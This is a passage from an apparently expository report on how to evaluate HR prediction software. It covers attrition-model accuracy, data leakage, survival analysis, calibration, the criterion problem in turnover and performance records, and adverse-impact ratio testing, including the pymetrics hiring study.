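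Some of the other AUCs look wrong. Logistic regression's AUC of 0.27 means that it usually gave leavers lower scores than stayers, yet the people it flagged were twice as likely as average to leave. The most likely explanation is that the calculation reversed the labels for the regression methods. If so, logistic regression's true AUC is about 0.73, slightly better than random forest's. Hess's conclusion that the two tree-based methods performed best would then rest on how many leavers each method caught at a cut-off of 50%, and Hess found that lowering the cut-off could improve the results. A firm choosing software should probably not pay extra for the more complex method on this evidence.

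Length of service and pay were the most important inputs in the tree-based models. Most employers already hold both in their core HR system, the database of jobs, salaries and dates. Crunchr's *Predicting Employee Turnover* concludes that "it is not possible to produce reliable individual-level flight risk predictions" from such data and recommends looking at patterns across the workforce instead. This conclusion is somewhat credible because Crunchr sells analytics to HR departments, and The Next Web includes it among products with predictive turnover features. A published AUC or precision would make the conclusion more credible.

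Tests that cover several employers have usually relied on data other than personnel records. Liu and Ge (2025), in *Employee Turnover Prediction*, predicted which individuals at many companies would change jobs within a set period, such as six months. They used public career profiles because firms rarely share internal records. Their model combines each person's career history with the pull of competing employers and the departures of colleagues in similar jobs, and they report that it outperformed several existing methods. That result does not establish that its forecasts are precise enough to act on. Liu and Ge intend the model for recruiters as well as employers. A wrong forecast wastes only a little of a recruiter's time, but it can do more damage if it leads a manager to treat a loyal employee as a likely leaver.

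### IBM's fictional employees

Many computer scientists have tested attrition models on a public dataset that IBM data scientists made up. It describes 1,470 fictional employees, 237 of whom leave. Hess counts more than 50 computer-science papers on attrition modelling over 20 years and lists their reliance on simulated data among the field's main limitations.

Some papers that use IBM's file of fictional employees report accuracy above 90%, but a program that predicts no departures would score 84%, because 84% of the employees in the file stay. More importantly, the file's creators made up its patterns, so finding them doesn't show how often real employees leave when their commute gets longer. The file is useful for teaching and for checking that code works.

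Data handling can raise the score further. Because leavers are the minority, researchers often rebalance the data, for example with SMOTE, which creates artificial leavers by blending the records of similar real ones. If they do this before setting aside a test group, some artificial leavers in the test group will be close copies of people in the training data. Hess avoided this by creating artificial cases only in the training data.

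Testing on balanced data also inflates precision. A model with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a precision of 70% when half the test cases are leavers, but only 31% when 16% are leavers, as in IBM's file.

### Leakage

Leakage means that the test data contain information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. It is common in personnel databases. A record extracted today for an employee who left last year may include the final length of service, a closed email account or a holiday balance settled on the last day, and a model can "predict" the departure from any of these. To prevent this, the analyst has to rebuild each record as it stood on the forecast date, which is difficult if the system overwrites old values.

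Sun (2025) used *WELD*, a dataset of facial expressions from 49 employees of a Chinese technology company, to try to predict who would leave. Ceiling cameras recorded the employees for two and a half years, and software estimated how likely each face was to be showing each of seven expressions, such as anger or sadness. The analysis covered 27 people with at least 30 days of recordings, 14 of whom left during the study.

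In a first attempt, Sun summarised each person's expressions over the whole period, including the days just before departure. The AUC was 0.99, which is nearly perfect, but such a prediction would be useless in practice because it comes when the person is already leaving. Prodoscore's claim of 89% accuracy may have the same problem, since it found that email activity fell most steeply in the last three weeks before people left.

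Sun then used only each person's first 30 days of recordings, and the best model's AUC dropped to 0.79. When Sun analysed the same early data with a survival model, which accounts for how long each person was observed, the result was 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

Sun attributes the gap to a subtler leak through length of service. People with short total service were over-represented among the leavers and had different expression patterns in their first month, so the model could have been detecting short service instead of signs that someone would resign. The expression data may also have partly revealed when a person arrived, since Sun found that the month explained about 30% of the day-to-day variation in mood scores and a change of recording software explained another 8%. Arrival date matters because someone who appeared in 2021 had more than two years in which to leave, while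 someone who appeared in early 2024 had a few months.

With only 27 people, none of these figures is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.79 is approximately 0.61 to 0.96. The survival analysis also used a different kind of model, which may explain some of the drop. The clearest lesson is that no later analysis came near the 0.99.

Leakage can affect careful studies too. Hess chose which inputs to keep based on their correlation with resignations in the April data, then used the same inputs for all seven months. In the samples of 500, a single decision tree identified 31% of leavers in April and no more than 3% in any other month. Hess suggests that decision trees may do better if the inputs are chosen again each month. It is at least as likely that the April test was easier because the April outcomes had already helped to choose the inputs.

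### Why the test must follow the calendar

A back-test should train the model on earlier records and test it on later ones, because the employer will use it to predict the future. For example, the analyst could train the model on records up to December 2024, score everyone as of 1 January 2025 and compare the scores with resignations during 2025. Repeating this with earlier dates shows whether accuracy is stable from year to year.

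Many studies divide the records into training and test data at random rather than by date. If the firm closed an office in June, some of the resulting departures end up in the training data and others in the test data. The model associates that office with departures and predicts the remaining ones correctly, although nobody could have done so in May. If each employee has a record for every month, a random division can also put the same person in both sets. Hess avoided this second problem by keeping the months separate, but still tested the model on colleagues from the same month. The results therefore show how well a model can predict the rest of April's departures, but a manager needs to know how well April's model works in the autumn.

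Conditions can change a great deal between a model's training and its use. Hess cites figures showing that 47.8 million American workers quit in 2021, over 50 million in 2022 and over 44 million in 2023. Lewis (2021) revisited IBM's claim in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, written for SHRM at the end of 2021, when the pandemic had changed many people's reasons for staying in a job or leaving it. A model trained before 2020 had no data from a year in which large numbers of people could work for an employer in another city.

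Testing on later data can also show that a complicated model is no more accurate than a simple one. Sun held back the last 90 days of the WELD recordings to test forecasts of the team's average mood. Assuming that each day would be like the day before was more accurate than all four of the more elaborate methods that Sun managed to run. The equivalent check for attrition software is to compare it with a simple rule, such as flagging everyone in their first two years.

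### Counting people who have not left yet

In an ordinary yes-or-no test, the analyst labels each person a leaver or a stayer. These labels are misleading when people have been at the firm for different lengths of time. Suppose Ana joined in January 2022 and resigned after 20 months, while Ben joined in November 2023 and was still there when the study ended six months later. Ana is labeled a leaver and Ben a stayer, so a model gets credit for ranking Ana as the greater risk, even though she was also still there after six months and Ben may yet resign.

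Survival models avoid this by predicting the time until someone leaves. Medical researchers developed many of the methods to study how long patients live. The model treats Ben's record as *censored*, meaning that he stayed at least six months and what happened next is unknown. The most widely used version, the Cox model, estimates the risk of leaving at each length of service *t* as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*),

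where *h*₀(*t*) is the typical risk at that point, *x* is a characteristic such as distance from work, and *β* shows how strongly it raises or lowers the risk. This suits attrition well, because risk tends to be highest soon after people join and a survival model accounts for that from the start. It can also give the chance of leaving within three, six or twelve months without the analyst building a separate model for each.

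The usual accuracy measure for a survival model is the concordance index. Among pairs of people where it is clear who left first, it is the share in which the model gave that person the higher risk. It leaves out Ana and Ben because Ben's record ends before Ana's departure. Like AUC, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Liu and Ge list survival analysis as one of the three main approaches to predicting turnover, alongside ordinary classification and deep learning. One of the replies that the same journal published to Speer and colleagues' guide is on event-history analysis, another name for survival analysis.

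### Whether 30% means 30%

AUC and the concordance index measure only ranking. If a vendor doubled every score, both would stay the same, although a manager who saw 60% instead of 30% might act very differently. *Calibration* is how closely predicted percentages match what happens. Among 100 people with scores near 30%, about 30 should leave. The analyst checks this by grouping people into score bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share who left.

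Rebalancing the training data distorts calibration. If 10% of staff leave and the analyst trains the model on equal numbers of leavers and stayers, the model behaves as if half of all staff leave. In principle, an employee whose true risk is 10% then gets a score of 50%, and one whose true risk is 25% gets 75%. The ranking is unaffected, so the vendor's AUC may look fine while the percentages managers see are far too high. The analyst can correct the scores afterwards, and a buyer should ask whether anyone has done so.

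The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Sun's best model scored 0.21. Giving all 27 people the same probability of 52%, the share who left, would have scored 0.25, so the improvement was small. In a firm where 10% leave, giving everybody 10% scores 0.09, so a vendor could advertise that score for a model that doesn't distinguish between employees at all.

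### What a back-test leaves unanswered

Even a flawless back-test applies only to the records it used. Its outcome data depend on how the firm coded each departure, and a good overall AUC can hide large differences in accuracy between groups of employees. A back-test also can't show whether acting on the scores improves retention, which takes an experiment. Past records reflect whatever managers did to keep people. If a firm gave engineers generous raises whenever they seemed restless, few engineers would have left, and the model will rate them as low risk. Those ratings may be wrong if the raises stop.

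A back-test is also a poor way to find out whether software predicts resignations better than a manager. Kropp and Visier both compared prediction software favourably with human guesses, but old personnel files rarely record whom a manager expected to resign. Analysts can calculate how often a random choice would have been right, but that is a much lower standard than the judgement of someone who talks to the team every day. For a proper comparison, a firm has to ask managers whom they expect to resign before showing them the scores, and then wait to see who does.

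## Whether the recorded outcome measures the right thing

Every accuracy figure for a prediction tool comes from comparing its scores with a recorded outcome. For an attrition model, that outcome is usually the code a manager entered when an employee left. For software that ranks workers, it may be a supervisor's rating, a customer's star rating or a count of finished tasks. A back-test shows how well the software predicts that record, which may capture only part of what the employer cares about.

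### The criterion problem

Psychologists call this the criterion problem. Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* that their colleagues insisted on validating tests but had done little to work out what the outcome measures should contain. SIOP's teaching note *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) lists the four faults Brogden and Taylor identified. *Criterion deficiency* means that the record leaves out part of the relevant outcome, and *criterion contamination* means that it includes something irrelevant. *Scale unit bias* means that equal steps in the record do not represent equal real differences, as when supervisors give fours freely but almost never give a five. *Criterion distortion* means that a combined measure gives its parts the wrong weights. For example, a call-centre dashboard might give speed 80% of the weight because it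 is easy to measure.

Some mismatch between the recorded outcome and the employer's actual goal is unavoidable. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) discusses the psychologist Thorndike's idea of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone, which is too abstract to measure directly. A firm that buys attrition software might want to avoid losing good people it could have kept, but its database lists everyone who resigned. That list includes people the firm was glad to see go and people who moved abroad with a partner, and it may omit a good engineer whose negotiated exit was recorded as a redundancy.

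*The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) describes how, by the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists had produced hundreds of studies of how well tests predicted outcomes, but had taken much more care over the tests than the outcomes. Critics accused them of using whichever outcome measure was most available. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed 75 years of this work and found a shift away from "brute prediction" towards checking the outcome measures themselves. A vendor that trains a model on whatever departure codes its customers hold is also choosing an outcome measure because it is available.

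The same test can look like an excellent or a mediocre predictor of job performance, depending on which outcome researchers record. In the 1980s, the US Marine Corps gave infantry riflemen hands-on tests of their duties and compared the results with aptitude scores from the military entrance exam. The National Research Council reports that the aptitude scores correlated 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live-fire shooting and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades. Part of the gap between navigation and shooting arose because the shooting test gave less consistent results, with a reliability of 0.45 against 0.73. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the test's reliability adjusts for this, and still gives 0.60 for navigation and 0.19 for shooting.

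### Random error and contamination by the score

Random error in the recorded outcome makes a tool look less predictive than it is. If the true correlation between a score and job performance is 0.20, and the performance ratings have a reliability of 0.65, the expected correlation in a study is 0.20 × √0.65, or about 0.16.

Contamination can have the opposite effect. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the decisions.

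A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *X* be the score and *T* the true outcome, both standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.20. The raters have seen the scores, and their ratings *C* lean slightly towards them:

*C* = 0.9*T* + 0.3*X*

The covariance of *C* with *X* is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.3 = 0.48. The variance of *C* is 0.9² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.20 = 1.008. The measured correlation is therefore 0.48 / √1.008, or about 0.48. The score appears to explain 23% of the variation in performance but actually explains 4%.

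*C* has a correlation of 0.96 with *T*, so even someone who could compare the ratings with the truth would find little wrong with them. But a useless score, with a true correlation of zero, would have a correlation of 0.32 with these ratings.

| State of the recorded outcome | Measured correlation if the true one is 0.20 | Measured correlation if the true one is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.20 | 0 |
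| Random error (reliability 0.65) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Raters saw the scores | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Raters saw the scores, and 35% of the variance is random error | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The usual correction for unreliability does not correct for contamination. Applied to the last row, it turns 0.39 back into 0.48, which is still more than double the true value. Checking whether supervisors agree would not reveal the problem either, because two supervisors who have seen the same score will tend to give similar ratings.

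The National Research Council, following Brogden and Taylor, considers contamination most serious when the extraneous factor correlates with the predictor. If one office's manager rates everybody generously and the algorithm's score is unrelated to office, the generosity acts like random error. But if the model uses office location as an input, it can learn to predict the manager's generosity, and the vendor's correlation between scores and ratings will rise.

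### How firms code departures

Most attrition models aim to predict only voluntary departures, so they need data on why people left, which is harder to record than whether they left.

*Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* (Campion, 1991) compared three accounts of the same departures from a university. When someone left, the supervisor had to choose a single reason from a list of 19 on the form that released the final pay cheque. Between 3 and 15 months later, Campion asked the supervisors and the former employees for their reasons in their own words, and let them give more than one. All three accounts were available for 278 people. The table shows some of the reasons, each as a percentage of all the reasons given in that account.

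| Reason for leaving | Personnel files | Supervisors | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher wages or career opportunity | 30.7% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Retirement | 21.8% | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| Personal factors | 11.3% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Health | 3.0% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Dissatisfied with working conditions | 0.4% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Dissatisfied with supervision | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.5% |

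The last row corresponds to one personnel file and about 44 leavers. Unsurprisingly, supervisors rarely gave themselves as the reason someone left. The form also discouraged this by requiring a written explanation for dissatisfaction or health but not for a move to better pay. The file and the leaver's own account shared at least one reason in 71% of cases. All three sources agreed on every reason in only 25% of cases, partly because the file had room for one reason and leavers gave 1.67 on average.

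A model trained on these files would learn that people leave for money and almost never because of their boss. The leavers' accounts are also imperfect, because memories change and some people may have blamed a supervisor for a stalled career. The study probably understates errors in recording dismissals, because the university excluded 35 sensitive cases, including some firings, from the survey of leavers.

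A different error occurs when records count people the firm pushed out as having quit. Campion notes that an employer may record "quit" instead of "fired" to save face, and that a marginal performer may agree to resign before being dismissed. Campion therefore treats voluntariness as a scale, from leaving for a better job offer at the voluntary end, through mutual agreement, to a layoff at the involuntary end. People who left because they were dissatisfied with supervision fell towards the involuntary end, even though many of them had formally resigned.

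A score can contaminate the recorded reasons for leaving without changing anybody's behaviour. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people flags 150 as likely to resign. During the year, 80 people clearly resign, 32 of them flagged, and another 40 leave in ambiguous circumstances, 16 of them flagged. If HR staff who have not seen the scores judge half the ambiguous exits in each group to be voluntary, the firm records 100 resignations, 40 of them by flagged people. Precision is 27% and sensitivity is 40%. If managers who know the scores instead record all 16 ambiguous exits by flagged people as resignations and the other 24 as dismissals, the firm records 96 resignations, 48 of them by flagged people. Precision rises to 32% and sensitivity to 50%, although the same people left for the same reasons.

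A careless data extract can also count a promotion as a resignation if the payroll system closes an employee's record when that person moves to a sister company. The model may then give high resignation-risk scores to ambitious people whom the group is developing. An analyst can catch this by matching the list of leavers against new starters elsewhere in the group.

Some evidence suggests that coding errors matter less for averages. In *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin (2019) studied people who left during mass layoffs, whom economists usually assume to have lost their jobs involuntarily. They matched official records with workers' own reasons for leaving and found that later earnings differed substantially by reason. Their estimates of the earnings losses from layoffs were still surprisingly close to estimates from the official records alone.

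An attrition model is less protected against mixing quits with layoffs, because it makes a forecast about each person. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement* (Birinci, Park and See, 2025) reports that, in Canadian records, people who quit and people who were laid off had sharply different characteristics. Those laid off in the run-up to a mass layoff were disproportionately less productive workers. A model trained on both groups together may give a high score to someone the firm is likely to dismiss, and a manager who takes the score to mean that the person may quit might offer them a retention bonus.

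### Losses that the firm regrets

Even a correctly coded resignation may not be a loss the employer wants to prevent. Researchers call turnover *functional* when it benefits the organisation and *dysfunctional* when it does harm. Campion used an existing scale with three questions for supervisors, about whether they would rehire the person, how good the person's work was, and how easily they could find someone as good. At the university, the average answers were near the middle of the scales, so the typical departure was neither clearly harmful nor clearly beneficial. The university also could not easily have avoided most of the departures.

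Counting only the resignations a firm regrets can make a large difference to a vendor's figures. If 60 of 150 flagged employees resign, the model's precision is 40%. If the firm would have wanted to keep only 20 of those 60, the model's precision for regretted losses is 13%, and a manager who contacts everyone on the list will mostly be talking to people who are staying or whom the firm does not mind losing.

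Training the model only on regretted losses brings back the problem of ratings. Campion found that supervisors tended to regard departures for better pay as dysfunctional, and departures over dissatisfaction with supervision as somewhat functional. The unhappy employees may have been weaker, or supervisors may have thought less of people who had fallen out with them. If a firm lets managers decide after employees leave which losses it regrets, a bad manager's best former employees may be left out of the data.

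### Ratings, stars and output

Software that evaluates or ranks workers needs a record of job performance, which is even harder to obtain than a record of attrition because performance has no equivalent of a leaving date. Employers often use supervisor ratings. Researchers usually estimate the reliability of these ratings by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same people, which gives the *interrater reliability*. For many years the standard figure was about 0.52, which *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* traces to studies from 1990 to 2000.

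Recent estimates are higher. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found an average of 0.65, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. It advises against using a single average for every job. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) also found 0.65 in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, using only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee. They argue that earlier estimates were too low because many studies compared a direct supervisor with a more senior manager who knew the employee less well.

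Vendors may use the reliability figure to correct their results upwards. A measured correlation of 0.16 becomes 0.20 if the vendor assumes a reliability of 0.65, and 0.22 if it assumes 0.52. A buyer should therefore ask which figure the vendor used and whether it came from a similar job.

Psychologists disagree about what these figures mean. The bibliography of SIOP's Principles includes Murphy and DeShon's article *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*. If two supervisors disagree because each sees a different side of someone's work, correcting for their disagreement as if it were noise inflates the result. Supervisors can also agree because they share a prejudice. SIOP's teaching note lists several things that make ratings less accurate, including whether the supervisor likes the employee, whether they share an ethnicity and what the supervisor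 expects of the employee's qualifications. A software score is a new source of such expectations. Vague ratings have also caused legal trouble, including for the Albemarle Paper Company at the US Supreme Court in 1975.

Customer ratings avoid the supervisor's prejudices but bring in the customer's, and they depend on things the worker can't control. A courier may get one star because the restaurant was late. Customers rarely see an employer's internal scores, but many apps show them the worker's average rating. Someone who sees 4.9 stars before the ride starts may be inclined to give five, so earlier ratings contaminate later ones.

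Gottfredson notes that critics faulted production and sales records, which seem more objective, for covering only part of performance and for reflecting working conditions outside the worker's control. When software assigns the work, those conditions can depend on the worker's score. If a sales team's software sends high scorers leads that convert at 12% and everyone else leads that convert at 8%, a high scorer and an equally skilled colleague with 100 leads each would make 12 and 8 sales. The vendor could then truthfully report that high scorers sell 50% more, even if the scores were random. This is separate from any effect the score has on how people work.

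Output records can also make a tool look better than it is by omitting part of good performance. Suppose good performance at a call centre consists equally of speed and solving the customer's problem, and the two are unrelated. A score correlates 0.40 with speed and −0.20 with solving problems, perhaps because it rewards people who hurry. Its correlation with overall performance is (0.40 − 0.20) / √2, or 0.14. If the firm records only speed, the study will find a correlation of 0.40, and a supervisor who relies on the score will favour people who solve fewer problems.

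### Resemblance to current employees

Some tools are trained without any measure of job performance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hiring vendor pymetrics trained such models. Job applicants played online games designed to measure traits like willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics recorded how at least 50 current employees in the role played the games, then trained a model to tell them apart from random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the standard practice was to recommend those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position.

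The criterion is therefore resemblance to incumbents, the people who already hold the job. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. If the employer picked its best performers, the criterion contained some information about performance, but the model compared them with random profiles and had no examples of people who had done the job badly.

This makes it easy for the model to learn the wrong thing. If 80% of a firm's accountants play cautiously, compared with 50% of people in the database, caution will help the model recognise an accountant. But if the bad accountants are as cautious as the good ones, caution won't help the firm choose between applicants. Incumbents may also share traits because of how the firm used to recruit or what the job has taught them. They also play without a job at stake, which could affect how they play.

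A high AUC on this task would show that the games distinguish the firm's staff from other people, but not that people who resemble the staff perform better. To find that out, the firm would have to record applicants' scores, hire some people from across the range of scores, and compare their later performance. Bommasani and colleagues use the data mainly to study how outcomes differ between racial groups and whether the same people are rejected repeatedly, and do not test whether the games predict performance.

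A vendor could easily apply the same method to current employees, for example by training a "leadership potential" model on a firm's existing directors and using it to rank staff for promotion. The model would learn what the people the firm has already promoted have in common, so any favouritism in past promotions would count as evidence of potential.

### Remedies and how well they work

The simplest protection against contamination is to keep scores away from raters and from anyone who codes departures. Direct evidence of how much difference this makes is scarce, so a firm may want to measure it. It could show the scores to a random half of its supervisors and compare the two halves at the end of the year. If the scores correlate 0.45 with ratings from supervisors who saw them and 0.20 with ratings from those who didn't, the 0.20 is the better estimate of how well the scores predict performance.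 Some of the gap might come from supervisors giving high scorers better opportunities, which would improve their actual performance, but that isn't evidence of accurate prediction either.

Collecting separate ratings for the validation study also helps a little. Speer and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.67 for supervisors' ratings collected for research and 0.60 for those collected for the organisation's ordinary use. With a true correlation of 0.20, the measured correlation would be about 0.16 with either kind of rating. The larger benefit may be that supervisors have less reason to distort a rating that doesn't affect anyone's pay, though reliability figures don't show whether this happens.

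An independent source for the outcome is more useful if it adds information that the first source lacks. Campion recommends asking supervisors as well as checking files, because supervisors are easy to reach and likely to respond. In that study, 90% of supervisors returned the questionnaire, compared with 62% of the former employees who could be reached. But supervisors gave dissatisfaction with supervision as a reason for leaving even less often than it appeared in the files, so a firm that wants to learn about bad managers has to ask the people who left.

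Employees' ratings of their own performance are a doubtful second measure. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisor ratings, across 115 samples and 37,752 people. A firm that averaged the two would be combining weakly related measures without knowing which was more accurate.

SIOP's teaching note favours using several criteria because they give a fuller picture of a programme's effects. For an attrition model, a firm might report results separately for all resignations, regretted resignations and preventable departures. A combined index would hide the fact that a tool, like the riflemen's exam, predicts one outcome well and another badly. But testing many outcomes, like trying many predictors, makes a fluke more likely, so the firm should name its main outcome before it sees the data.

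Auditing the recorded reasons for leaving is probably the most practical remedy for attrition models. Campion suggests recording up to three reasons for each departure, getting input from leavers or HR staff, and replacing vague categories such as "personal reasons", which often meant that someone had decided to stay at home with a new baby. For an existing model, the firm can draw a random sample of recorded resignations, ask each leaver what happened, and recalculate the model's precision with the corrected reasons. A small sample gives only a rough answer. If 10 of 50 records are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%.

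Analysts can disagree even when they code carefully. In Campion's study, HR staff explained the university's categories to two analysts, who then independently sorted the written reasons into them. The analysts agreed on at least one category for more than 90% of respondents, but on the complete set of reasons for only about 70%.

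## Comparing outcomes across groups with adverse-impact ratios

To check a vendor's claim that its product is fair, an employer can compare how often people in each group get the favourable outcome, such as a place on a training programme. The usual method is the adverse-impact ratio, which US federal agencies adopted with hiring and promotion tests in mind. The arithmetic is the same for attrition scores.

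### The calculation

Suppose a firm with 600 women and 800 men wants to avoid training people who are about to resign. It buys an attrition model and opens its leadership programme only to staff with low scores. As a result, 300 women and 560 men qualify.

A group's *selection rate* is the number of its members who get the favourable outcome divided by the number considered. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the selection rate is 50% for women and 70% for men, the impact ratio for women is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71.

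Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of female or minority candidates.

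The usual check for statistical significance is the *two-proportion z-test*. It compares the gap between two selection rates with the gaps that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. A *z* of 1.96 or more, in either direction, is significant at the 5% level.

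In the example, *p* is 860 / 1,400, or 0.614, and the denominator is 0.0263. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by 0.0263 gives a *z* of about 7.6, which practically rules out chance. If women had qualified at the men's rate, 420 of them could have joined the programme instead of 300.

### One score, two decisions

Now suppose the firm uses the same scores to give retention bonuses to everyone whose risk was too high for the programme. The bonus goes to 50% of women (300) and 30% of men (240). The men's impact ratio is 0.60, and *z* is again 7.6 because the rates for the same two groups are again 20 percentage points apart.

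The same model disadvantages women when used for the programme and men when used for the bonus. A vendor therefore can't give an impact ratio for an attrition score without specifying the decision it is used for. A buyer who hears that a model has "no adverse impact" should ask which decision the vendor tested and whether it favoured high or low scorers.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts as selection. Suppose software that ranks workers leads a firm to dismiss 2% of its women and 1% of its men. The ratio of women's to men's retention rates is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99, which easily passes the four-fifths rule even though women are dismissed at twice the rate of men. With 6,000 women and 8,000 men, *z* for the difference in rates would be about 4.9. For rare penalties, such as dismissals or cancelled shifts, the significance test and the raw numbers are more informative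 than the ratio.

### Small samples and cut-offs

The ratio and the z-test often disagree, because the ratio ignores the number of people and *z* depends heavily on it.

| Women who qualify | Men who qualify | Women's impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 600 | 560 of 800 | 0.71 | 7.6 |
| 15 of 30 | 28 of 40 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 4,080 of 6,000 | 5,600 of 8,000 | 0.97 | 2.5 |

The small firm in the second row fails the four-fifths rule but has no significant difference. The large firm in the third row passes the rule but has a significant difference, though a gap of two percentage points may not matter much in practice.

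*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule misses many real disparities and often flags procedures that treat groups alike. By a rough calculation, if 50 women and 50 men each have a 50% chance of qualifying, the lower group's pass rate will fall below 80% of the higher group's by chance about a quarter of the time. The z-test will raise a false alarm only about 5% of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 70%, the rule will miss the difference about a quarter of the time, and the z-test will miss it nearly half the time.

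In a dispute over promotions in Houston, the promotion process as a whole violated the four-fifths rule, but none of the significance tests found a significant difference, according to DCI Consulting's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston*. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gave a p-value of 0.15. DCI cautions that both the rule and the significance tests can be unreliable when few people are involved. Courts have differed over which kind of evidence should decide such a case.

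The cut-off can change the ratio just as much. Suppose women's and men's scores in the firm of 1,400 follow bell curves with the same spread, and women's average score is just enough higher to produce the original rates of 50% and 70%. By moving the cut-off, the firm can admit more or fewer people to the programme without changing anyone's score.

| Cut-off | Women who qualify | Men who qualify | Women's impact ratio |
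|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Original | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Lenient | 90% | 96% | 0.93 |

A vendor could truthfully report an adverse-impact ratio of 0.93 at one cut-off for a model that a customer will use at a stricter one. The customer needs the ratio at the cut-off its managers will apply or, if they rank people instead, the ratio for the number of places available.

### Which people to compare

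The ratio also depends on whom the analyst includes. Suppose the leadership programme is open only to full-time staff, which leaves 400 of the 600 women and 700 of the 800 men. All of the 300 women and 560 men with low scores work full time. Among eligible staff, 75% of women and 80% of men have low scores, so the women's ratio is 0.94. The attrition score now looks fine, but the eligibility rule admits 67% of women and 87.5% of men, a ratio of 0.76. A firm that tests only the software would miss much of the disadvantage to women.

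Combining data from different jobs can create an apparent gap in selection rates. Training slides from NILG (2026), the National Industry Liaison Group for US federal contractors, give the example of an employer who selects 90 of 225 women and 90 of 150 men. The selection rates are 40% for women and 60% for men, a difference of 3.8 standard deviations (*z* = 3.8). But among applicants for engineering jobs, the employer selected every woman and 71.4% of the men. The women's lower overall rate must come from the other job in the example, financial analyst, and may reflect that many women applied for posts that were hard to get.

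Combining jobs can also hide a gap. Suppose 200 women and 200 men work in sales, and the same numbers work in engineering. A model qualifies 160 women and 100 men in sales, and 100 women and 160 men in engineering. Overall, 260 women and 260 men qualify, so the ratio is 1.0, but in each job one sex qualifies at only 0.63 times the rate of the other.

### Four million job applications

The best large-scale evidence on pooling comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics had scored all the applications from how applicants played its online games. Across the whole dataset, its models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, above the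 0.80 threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics had reached a similar conclusion from combined figures.

The researchers then calculated the ratios separately for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the z-test was significant. Following federal guidance, they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. That left 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, of which 136, or 17.6%, met both conditions.

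Testing hundreds of positions, like trying many predictors, will produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers applied the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*. The analyst ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the tenth smallest, and 0.05 for the largest. The analyst finds the last test in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and counts that test and all those before it as significant. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of the significant results.

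After the correction, 82 positions still showed adverse impact against Black applicants, or 10.6% of those with enough data. The figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. The affected positions were relatively popular with Black applicants and received about a quarter of their applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. The researchers note that the uncorrected figure of 17.6% may still matter to an employer, because the EEOC could choose to investigate any position that shows adverse impact.

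Combining positions by occupation type hid most of the adverse impact. Among computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 16.7% of individual positions showed adverse impact after the correction. The guidance for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, does not address this difference between combined and position-level results.

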